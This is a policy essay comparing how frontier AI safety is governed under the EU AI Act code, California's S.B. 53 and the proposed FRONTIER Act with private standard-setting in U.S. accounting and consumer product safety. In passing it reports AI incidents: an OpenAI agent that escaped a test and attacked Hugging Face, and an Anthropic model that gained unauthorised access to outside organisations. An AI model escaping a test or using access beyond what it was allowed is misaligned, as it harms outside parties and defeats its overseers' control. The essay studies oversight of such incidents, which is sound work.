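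On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the news site Euractiv that the questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

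The Hugging Face attack is the first hard case. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the post.

By October the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI about the attack and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says legal experts dispute whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the act mainly regulates models that companies place on the market,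 and OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers a model's whole life cycle, including development. But the code has no legal force of its own, so the Commission can't use it to punish a company for an incident the act doesn't cover.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A draft regulation would allow more time for investigations this long by restarting the five-year time limit on fines at each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo 2026, in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

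Staffing is a more immediate constraint. The code's chairs recommended in July 2025 that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people. A year later, the office's evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Late standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were supposed to rely on ordinary harmonised standards. The Commission requested these in 2023, but the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The EU then amended the act through the AI Omnibus. The rules for some high-risk systems will now apply only from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the standards weren't ready.

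The delay is understandable because companies need to know how to comply. But slow work by a private committee can then postpone a law. Many of the committee's members come from companies that would have to obey the law, and those companies can benefit from a delay even if they didn't plan it.

The rules for general-purpose models avoided this. The code came out more than two months after the act's deadline, but the duties still applied from August 2025 as planned. The act lets the Commission write common rules if a code is late or inadequate, which gives the drafters a reason to finish. No harmonised standard has replaced the code, because the Commission's 2023 request covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

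### California's version and what OpenAI asked for

S.B. 53 lets developers report critical safety incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if California's Office of Emergency Services has designated that document as an alternative (section 22757.13(h) to (j)). The document must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

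A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet the standard violates S.B. 53, and a large developer can face the usual penalty. A voluntary federal guidance document can thus become binding on a company that chooses it.

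This protects the company more than a presumption would, because the state can't argue that a developer met the federal standard but reported inadequately. The legislature limited the choice to incident reporting, so a developer must still follow its published framework. The office must also revoke the designation if the federal government weakens its document below California's level. This solves much of the problem with moving references, although a weaker text could apply until the office acts. The federal document doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could no longer learn of incidents directly.

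The office does not appear to have designated any document by early December 2026, and it has few to choose from. The federal scheme of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to models before release, and the agreements between developers and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concern testing, so neither is an incident-reporting standard.

OpenAI had asked for far more in a letter to Governor Newsom on 12 August 2025. It proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI argued that this would avoid duplicate and conflicting rules.

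The argument has some merit, because the EU chapter is stricter than S.B. 53 on thresholds, outside evaluation and incidents, and a company that followed it would satisfy most of California's aims. But OpenAI proposed that signing be enough, whereas S.B. 53 requires a company to meet the standard. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and in the code's first year the Commission treated companies that hadn't implemented everything as acting in good faith. California would have relied on the Commission to hold signatories to the code before the Commission could impose fines.

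The federal half of the proposal was weaker still, because an agreement to let a government agency test a model doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard. Californians would also have lost the right to read the company's framework, though the company could still have chosen to publish it.

### When does a safe route raise practice?

A code that counts as proof of compliance gives companies below its standard a reason to improve, but gives companies above it no further legal reward. Suppose a code required practices that score 25% on the SaferAI researchers' scale. Cohere, at 8%, would have a strong reason to improve, while Anthropic, at 34%, could drop nine points and still comply. The overall effect on companies' practices depends on how the code compares with what they already do, and on whether it keeps being updated.

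The EU chapter is clearly ahead of most company frameworks and has begun to influence them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws mainly on the chapter and secondarily on S.B. 53 and existing company policies. The research centre CSET calls the chapter a "minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations elsewhere.

It is less certain whether the standard will keep moving. Frameworks and model evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and governance, beyond best practice. If one laboratory develops a better test, the others may have to adopt it or something as good. Many other measures need only be "appropriate", and best practice is enough for those. The chapter defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. If twelve companies all relaxed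 the same safeguard, they could therefore lower this part of the standard without any change to the code's text.

The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, but signatories may decline to sign a stricter version. A company that declined would have to justify its methods separately, probably against the new version, which limits what it could gain by refusing. The drafters also asked for emergency updates in exceptional cases, because the field can change a lot in two years.

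When a regulator has to accept a code as proof of compliance, a weak code protects companies from enforcement. In the EU, the statutory duty still applies to companies that sign, and the AI Office can test their models itself. If OpenAI's proposal had become law, California could not have enforced such a duty against a company that had signed and then done little, or tested its models.

The AI Office's legal power to look beyond the text is useful only if it has the means to do so. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. GovAI found that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. In November, several organisations, two members of the European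 Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, starting with those about computing power and evaluation results.

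## Accounting: private rule-makers under public supervision

Under the EU's approach, a company may ignore a private standard if it can show that its own method satisfies the law. Delegation removes that option, because the private body's rules bind everyone the law covers. Accounting for American public companies has worked this way for decades. A private board writes the rules, and a federal agency enforces them.

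### Three private bodies

The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave the federal government power over how companies that sell shares to the public prepare their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), created in 1934, could have written the accounting rules itself, but in 1938 it chose to rely mostly on accountants to write them. It announced that it would presume accounts misleading if they used methods without "substantial authoritative support".

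The accountants' professional association supplied that support through its Committee on Accounting Procedure, a group of part-time volunteers. Over about twenty years they issued 51 bulletins, mostly on whatever problem was pressing. They often accepted several methods for the same transaction, so two identical companies could report different profits.

In 1959 the association replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board. Its members were still unpaid and kept their jobs, mostly at accounting firms whose clients had to follow the board's rules. The first serious challenge to the board's authority came in 1962, when Congress introduced a tax credit of up to 7% for companies that bought equipment. A company buying a $10 million machine with a ten-year life could save $700,000. The board wanted companies to spread that gain over the machine's life, adding $70,000 a year to profit,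 but many preferred to report it all at once. The SEC allowed both methods, and the board gave in. When the board tried again in 1971, Congress passed a law that let companies choose.

A committee led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, then recommended a more independent body. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) began work in July 1973 with seven full-time, paid members, who had to leave their previous employers. That December the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative. New FASB rules bind companies without a vote by the SEC, so the SEC's policy is a moving reference, which many legislatures avoid.

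The SEC kept the power to overrule FASB and soon used it. FASB had told oil and gas companies to charge the cost of unsuccessful wells against profit immediately. Smaller producers objected that this would make their profits look worse, and in 1978 the SEC refused to require it.

### The stock-option dispute

An employee stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Under a 1972 rule, companies usually recorded its cost as the share price on the day of the grant minus the price the employee would pay. If both prices were $50, the recorded cost was zero.

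Such an option is still valuable, because the employee gains if the share price rises and loses nothing if it falls. The Black–Scholes formula estimates an option's value from the two prices, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates. For a five-year option on a $50 share that pays no dividend, with an interest rate of 4% and annual volatility of 30%, the formula gives about $17. A company that granted a million of these options recorded no expense under the old rule. In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies record the estimated value, here about $17 million, as an expense over the years that employees had to work to earn the options.

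Companies, especially in Silicon Valley, fought the proposal. They argued that the formula was unreliable for employee options, which employees can't sell and often lose when they leave. This objection was fair, though the old rule's estimate of zero was clearly wrong too. They also argued that young companies would report losses and struggle to raise money. That argument is weaker, because the options are a cost whether or not the accounts include them.

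The companies lobbied Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who led the opposition, introduced a bill in October that would have required the SEC to approve every new FASB standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, also pressed FASB to back down, and later called this his biggest mistake at the agency. FASB dropped the requirement in December. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to record the expense but let them disclose it in a footnote instead, which almost every large company chose to do. FASB wrote in the standard that it had chosen disclosure to end a divisive debate, not because it thought disclosure was the best answer.

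Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from investors. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Section 108 lets the SEC recognise a private body's accounting standards only if the body meets certain conditions. One is that most of its trustees have had no ties to accounting firms for at least two years. Section 109 replaced donations from accounting firms and companies with a compulsory fee on public companies, based on their market value. Enron had considered giving $500,000 to the body overseeing international accounting standards, and an email from Enron's auditor shows that the company wanted to know whether the gift would buy access to rule-making.

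FASB again proposed compulsory expensing in March 2004 and received more than 14,000 comment letters. In July the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the expense to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives. The Senate never took up the bill, and in December FASB made expensing compulsory.

### Who controls a private rule-maker

The companies could ask Congress to take away FASB's authority, and in 1994 that threat was enough to make FASB back down, so they didn't need to control its seven members. Any private body that writes rules for AI developers on the government's behalf is in a similar position, because it can lose its powers whenever its rules become expensive for anyone with allies in Congress.

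Several changes besides the Sarbanes-Oxley funding rules could help explain the different result in 2004. The accounting scandals had made investors angry, and the international standards board had just required expensing. Hundreds of American companies had also begun to record the expense voluntarily, which helped the binding rule get adopted by making it hard to argue that nobody could calculate the expense. The footnotes probably helped too, since they gave investors years of figures to examine. This is some support for starting with disclosure, as California did in S.B. 53, although the stronger rule came nine years later, after a wave of corporate fraud.

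The financial crisis was a better test of the funding rules. In March 2009 members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to relax the rules that made banks report falling market prices as losses, and threatened to legislate if he didn't. FASB voted for changes three weeks later. A compulsory fee stops companies from withdrawing a rule-maker's money, but it doesn't protect the rule-maker from pressure from Congress.

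### From peer review to public inspection

Accounting rules determine how a company calculates its profit, and an auditor checks whether the company followed them. Good rules are of little use if the auditor doesn't look closely. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a financial reason not to, because Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit.

Auditors largely regulated themselves at the time. Since the late 1970s, firms had reviewed each other's procedures under a Public Oversight Board that the profession paid for. In 2000 the accountants' association cut off funding for the board's special reviews of whether auditors were independent of their clients. Deloitte, a competitor, gave Andersen a clean review that became public about a month after Enron's bankruptcy. In January 2002 the oversight board voted to disband.

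Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. It registers audit firms and can fine them, writes auditing standards, and inspects the largest firms every year. Fees from public companies and brokers pay for it, and at most two of its members may be accountants. The act also bans auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

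These protections work better against the auditors than against the government. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court left the board in place but allowed the SEC to remove its members at will. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't qualify for the special budget procedure. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The next month the board delayed a new quality-control standard for audit firms by a year. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the board about 9% below the previous year's, and in January 2026 it appointed a new chairman and three other members to the board.

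Supporters of these changes can argue that an elected government should be able to direct a body with such broad powers, and that the board had become expensive and too eager to punish. But an audit regulator whose policies change with each administration gives investors less assurance than the 2002 act seemed to offer.

### Europe kept a veto

The EU also relies on a private body, the International Accounting Standards Board in London, for accounting rules, but it examines each one before it becomes law. A 2002 regulation required listed companies to use the board's international standards in their group accounts from 2005. Each standard binds European companies only after the European Commission has adopted it, with advice from a technical group and a vote by member states. The standard must be compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances and serve "the European public good".

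In 2004 the Commission adopted the standard on financial instruments but left out two parts, after banks, particularly in France, complained that the standard would make their reported results volatile. The standards board amended one of those parts, and the EU adopted the amended version in 2005. The EU continued to leave out the other part, which covered how banks account for hedges against changes in interest rates.

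The threat of a veto can also change a standard before anyone votes. In October 2008, under pressure from the Commission, the board let banks reclassify some assets so they could avoid reporting further falls in market value. It acted within days, without its usual public consultation.

The EU prevented a private body from changing the law by itself. But governments used their control largely to make banks' results look steadier, which was not obviously good for investors. A public veto makes someone accountable for a private rule, but it also gives companies another official to lobby.

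### Verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a similar combination of private experts and public supervision for frontier AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations. This requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

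The table compares these verifiers with the auditors of public companies.

| | Auditor of a public company | Verifier under the July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits it | States license accountants; the oversight board registers firms | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses it | The company's independent directors | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | Not stated; presumably the developer |
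| Question it answers | Do the accounts fairly follow the accounting rules? | Do the safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? |
| Methods | Common auditing standards | Its own, within federal minimum requirements |
| Who receives the report | Investors | The government and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
| Lawsuits over failures | Investors can sue | Only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

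An applicant for a licence must submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary may license the applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. This gives the government a veto over methods, much as the EU has over accounting standards. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it warned of the problem and the developer failed to act.

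Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, favours it because verifiers can compete and improve their methods while working to one public standard. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also sees competition among specialists as an advantage. But licensed verifiers could still differ in how thoroughly they check, and because developers choose the verifier, verifiers may compete to be lenient.

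The bill sets stricter rules for a separate annual audit, which checks whether a developer has complied with its own framework. It forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment that depends on the audit's result. The section on verifiers contains neither rule. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and could include both, but a later Under Secretary could remove them.

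An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), suggests that how auditors are assigned and paid greatly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

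The reporting rules are the strongest part of the July bill. At least every six months, a verifier must send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If a verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict the model.

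A verifier can't block a release itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would still do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a risky model. Developers would indeed make the first decision, but the verifier would assess their safeguards against the same benchmark and tell the government if they fell short.

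The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praising verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill mostly protects them from that accountability. A practical reason for immunity is that no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the threat of lawsuits gives financial auditors a reason to be careful. Without that threat, keeping verifiers careful depends almost entirely on the government's willingness to revoke their licences.

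The office that would make those decisions looks fragile. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill's fee on large developers covers only the cost of registering them. The accounting oversight board has its own inspectors and dedicated funding, yet political pressure still changed its leadership within a year.

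Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had asked in July for clearer auditing provisions. The evidence from accounting and Gujarat suggests that the most valuable revision would be for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a compulsory fee on developers. Extending the annual audit's ban on result-based pay to verifiers would be a smaller change and probably easier to pass.

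### Where the analogy fails

Accountants may disagree about what an option is worth, but they all measure it in money, and sales and bankruptcies eventually show who was wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls "the benchmark for IVO assessment", but there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

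Suppose a verifier expresses a model's benefits and risks in dollars, which the bill doesn't require. It expects the model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would prefer to hire the one that would pass its model.

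Experience won't quickly show which verifier is worse either. If a lax verifier's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful verifier's client has a 0.1% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one and the second about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which verifier was better. Financial auditors have had decades of frauds, bankruptcies and corrected accounts to learn from. Reports of smaller incidents, such as a model escaping from a test, could give AI verifiers something similar, but nobody knows how well small incidents predict large ones.

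Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison than auditors. They use their own methods to estimate the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. They had a common unit and long records of past defaults but still failed badly before the 2008 crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

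The lack of settled methods also creates a problem with licensing. Under the July bill, verification becomes mandatory one year after the government licenses the first verifier that has room for a client. If the Under Secretary took the required finding of adequacy literally, he or she might license nobody, and verification would never become mandatory. To get the system started, the Under Secretary would have to approve methods that nobody has shown to work. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for verifiers to take years to set up in any case.

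Accounting is a better guide to checking facts than to judging risk. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with invoices and bank statements from the time, and doesn't certify that the business is a good investment. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The bill gives verifiers access to a developer's records, but its section on verification doesn't specify which records a developer must make while training a model. With good records, a verifier could establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results, and whether anyone changed a threshold before release. A second verifier repeating those checks should get the same answer.

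## Product safety: a regulator that must try voluntary standards first

Unlike FASB's accounting rules, which the SEC enforces, most private safety standards for American consumer products are not legally binding. They can still stop the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), from making its own rule, because Congress has required it since 1981 to defer to voluntary standards that are good enough.

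### What the Commission has to prove

The U.S. Congress, in the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), gave the Commission power to set safety standards for household products. The 1981 amendments say that it "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply substantially. Where companies have already adopted a voluntary standard, the Commission can therefore issue a binding rule only if it makes one of two findings:

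1. The voluntary standard probably won't reduce the risk enough, even if companies follow it.
2. Companies are unlikely to comply with it substantially.

The act doesn't define how much reduction is adequate or how much compliance is substantial. To judge whether the reduction is adequate, the Commission needs to know how many people a product injures and how many of the products involved met the standard. It also has to predict whether injuries will fall as people replace older products. To judge whether compliance is substantial, it has to find out which products on the market meet the standard and whether the remaining manufacturers are likely to adopt it.

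The industry can change its voluntary standard while the Commission is working on a rule. When the Commission opens a proceeding by advance notice, it must invite people to submit plans for a new or better voluntary standard. Before it proposes a rule, it must explain why those plans probably won't produce an adequate standard within a reasonable time. If the industry approves an adequate standard and the Commission expects substantial compliance, the Commission must drop its own rule, even if the standard hasn't taken effect yet. This may protect the public sooner. But the Commission also has to study revisions that turn out to be too weak, and collecting injury data on new products can take years.

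A manufacturer can challenge the final rule in a federal appeals court, which may uphold it only if "substantial evidence" supports the Commission's findings. The Commission must also have found that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a court struck down a ban on foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde, partly because the Commission's estimate of the cancer risk relied on a single rat study.

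Adler (2019), in *Statement of Robert S. Adler, Commissioner*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Commission wrote about 24 safety rules in its first eight years and only 10 under the 1981 procedures in the next 38. He wanted Congress to repeal those procedures, which he said slowed rulemaking without improving the rules. His count doesn't isolate the effect of deferring to voluntary standards, because Congress added cost-benefit requirements at the same time.

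A low number of rules may also mean that some voluntary standards worked. According to *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children*, reported baby-walker injuries fell from 20,100 in 1995 to 8,800 in 1999. During those years, manufacturers adopted a voluntary standard meant to stop walkers from falling down stairs.

### Twenty-two years of table saws

The operator of a table saw pushes wood by hand into a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table. In 2017, American emergency departments treated about 26,500 blade injuries, including 2,800 amputations, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Counting injuries treated elsewhere, the total was about 49,000. The Commission put the annual cost to society at $3.97 billion, more than two-thirds of it for pain and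 suffering.

Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, had invented a way to prevent most of the serious injuries. His saw applies a small voltage to its blade, as Adler (2017) explained in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*. When a hand touches the blade, the current changes and triggers a brake. The brake jams a piece of aluminium into the blade and stops it in less than five milliseconds. The operator gets a small cut. Gass tested the system on hot dogs and then on his own finger. He couldn't persuade the established manufacturers to license it, so he and two colleagues began selling their own saws as SawStop in 2004.

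In April 2003 they had petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws. The Commission voted 2–1 to grant the petition in July 2006 but lost its quorum four days later and didn't publish an advance notice until October 2011.

By then the industry had changed its voluntary standard. From January 2010, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the private body responsible for the standard, required a new type of blade guard and a riving knife, a metal plate that keeps the cut wood from closing on the blade. The Commission had to work out whether these were enough. Users often remove guards because some cuts are impossible with them on. In the Commission's 2017 study, 25 cases involved saws with the new type of guard, and the guard was not in use in 22 of them.

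The Commission estimated that emergency departments treated about 30,100 injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, although far more saws had the new guards by 2021. This is good evidence that the standard was inadequate, but a manufacturer could have challenged it in court. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6,000 either way, which is large enough to hide a modest improvement. Injuries per 10,000 saws fell from 34.7 to 29.9, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The 2017 study also suggested that saws with the new guards might be somewhat safer than older ones.

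UL tried to add blade-stopping technology to the voluntary standard. It held ballots on performance requirements in 2015 and 2016, with support from the Commission's staff, but both ballots failed. Adler wrote that industry participants had voted overwhelmingly against the requirements.

The Commission proposed a binding rule in May 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. Both times it proposed to find the voluntary standard inadequate. In the proposed test, a probe standing in for a finger moved toward the blade at one metre per second, and the saw passed if it cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe. In 2023 the Commission estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

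The rule drew serious objections. The cheapest saws would have more than doubled in price, to $400 or more, and the Commission thought sales might fall by 17% to 50%. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) warned that most, if not all, small manufacturers would leave the market. SawStop had also used its patents to keep a competing Bosch saw out of the United States, so competitors feared they would have to buy licences from it.

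Another commissioner, Joe Mohorovic, argued in 2017 that people who wanted the technology could already buy it. Adler answered that other people bear roughly $1 billion of the injury costs each year, for example through insurance premiums and taxes.

The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it would abandon the rule. By then, President Trump had removed three commissioners and the Supreme Court had stayed a ruling reinstating them (Morrison Foerster, *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*). SawStop now has a German owner, and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would not spend resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors".

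The formal withdrawal followed on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the Commission wrote only that it no longer intended to issue a final rule, and it made no finding that the voluntary standard worked. It offered no evidence for abandoning the rule, though adopting it would have required evidence that could survive in court.

Deference was only one reason for this outcome. The lost quorum, the patents and the change of government also contributed, and the repeated injury studies were largely due to the cost-benefit requirement. But deference lengthened the delay, because the Commission had to wait for data on the new guards. It also gave manufacturers little reason to accept a stricter voluntary standard, since they could vote down UL's proposal twice and keep selling the same saws.

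### Congress changes the order

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 in response to headlines about lead in toys, as Adler recalled in The Regulatory Review. The act left the 1981 procedures in place but created faster ones for children's products.

For toys, Congress took F963, an existing voluntary standard from the private standards body ASTM International, and made most of it binding 180 days after the act became law, according to the U.S. Code. The act incorporated the standard by reference, and the requirement took effect without any decision by the Commission.

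For cribs, strollers and other durable infant products, *15 USC 2056a* requires the Commission to issue binding standards that are "substantially the same as" the voluntary ones, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The Commission had to start within a year and then complete standards for at least two product categories every six months. Courts don't apply the substantial-evidence test to these rules. By Adler's count, the Commission had issued about 20 of them by June 2019, twice as many as the 1981 procedures had produced in 38 years.

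The faster procedure had drawbacks. *When Benefit-Cost Analysis Becomes Optional* (2019) found that the Commission stopped doing cost-benefit analysis for these rules once the law no longer required it, despite long experience with the method. In 2011 Congress also relaxed some of the act's testing requirements after complaints from small manufacturers.

It is harder to show that the 2008 act made children safer. Adler cited a fall of more than 70% in crib deaths, but he counted from the agency's early years, and the CPSC (2004) had reported a significant decline before the act passed. Voluntary standards had left some dangerous cribs on the market. The Consumer Federation of America (2018), an advocacy group, counted more than 11 million cribs recalled since 2007, after incidents that included 153 deaths. But the Pacific Legal Foundation, a critic of the CPSC, attributes 82% of crib-related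 deaths between 2002 and 2021 to misuse, which a better crib may not prevent.

Baby walkers allow a better comparison. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims et al., 2018) found that injuries fell by 84.5% between 1990 and 2003, before the binding standard of 2010. Average yearly injuries were 22.7% lower in the four years after that standard than in the four years before it. Fewer families may also have been using walkers, so neither figure measures the effect of a standard alone. Still, most of the improvement came before the binding standard, which is the best evidence here for deferring to voluntary standards.

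Congress tried another arrangement for dressers, which can fall on children who climb them. The Commission published its own rule in November 2022. A month later, President Biden signed the STURDY Act, which let a voluntary standard replace that rule as the binding standard if it included tests that Congress had chosen. According to Sun Times News' *Final safety standard adopted for dressers and other clothing storage units*, the standard had to test dressers on carpet, with loaded drawers and several drawers open, and under forces simulating children of up to 60 pounds.

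ASTM approved a revised standard about five weeks after the signing, but CPSC staff had already been working with manufacturers and consumer groups for more than five years, according to the agency's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023). The Commission adopted the standard in April 2023, and its own rule never took effect. The new standard covers only dressers made after 1 September 2023, and families keep dressers for a long time, so injury totals will be slow to show whether it works.

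| | 1981 procedures | Toys, 2008 | Infant products, 2008 | Dressers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | The voluntary standard is inadequate, or companies won't follow it | Nothing | Nothing to match the voluntary standard; a further safety gain to exceed it | The voluntary standard includes Congress's tests |
| Deadline | 12 months from advance notice to proposal, then 60 days to finish; the Commission can extend both | 180 days | A year to start, then two categories every six months | One year |
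| If the voluntary standard is weak | It remains voluntary until the Commission proves its case | It binds anyway, and the Commission can add stricter rules | The Commission can require more | The Commission must write its own standard |

### A deference clause for frontier AI

Congress could create an AI safety agency and require it to rely on the industry's voluntary standard for catastrophic risk unless it could make one of the two findings in the 1981 law. This clause would let the government impose binding rules once it had made either finding, unlike the bar on mandatory licensing in the June 2026 executive order. But either finding would be much harder to prove for catastrophic AI risk than for table saws.

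For the first finding, the agency would have to show that the risk would remain too high even if every developer followed the standard. The Commission could count finger injuries, but the most convincing proof that an AI standard was inadequate would be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Frontier AI has not yet caused mass harm, so the agency would need indirect evidence, such as models' scores on weapons-related tests, experts' success in getting around safeguards, and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could answer that a test score is not an injury and that nobody died in the attack. The agency would be in roughly the Commission's position in *Gulf South*, asking a court to accept a prediction about people based on an experiment on something else.

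A cost-benefit requirement would make this worse, because the agency would have to put a value on preventing an event of unknown probability. Even for ordinary products, the result depends on contested methods. In February 2026 the CPSC (2026) reversed a 2024 policy on valuing children's lives, which it said had double-counted them. The same injuries can therefore justify a rule under one administration but not the next.

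"Substantial compliance" is a poor test for AI, even though the second finding looks easier. If 11 out of 12 saw manufacturers of similar size fit a blade brake, the public gets about 92% of the benefit. But one frontier developer that ignores a safety standard can still cause the whole catastrophe, even if the other 11 follow it. A clause written for AI would need to let the agency act when even one frontier developer doesn't comply. The agency would also need access to the companies' records, since outsiders have had trouble telling whether developers kept their loosely worded commitments.

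Voluntary AI policies also change faster than an agency can study them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If the agency had to gather new evidence for each revision, it might never finish, even if no company was trying to delay it.

There is still a case for deferring to voluntary standards. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and they can update a standard faster than an agency can amend a rule. The SawStop patents show how a binding rule can favour one company. Developers also have a reason to write a strong standard if they believe a weak one will lead to a binding rule. The saw manufacturers had little reason to believe this, and AI developers would have even less if the agency had to prove a risk that nobody can measure.

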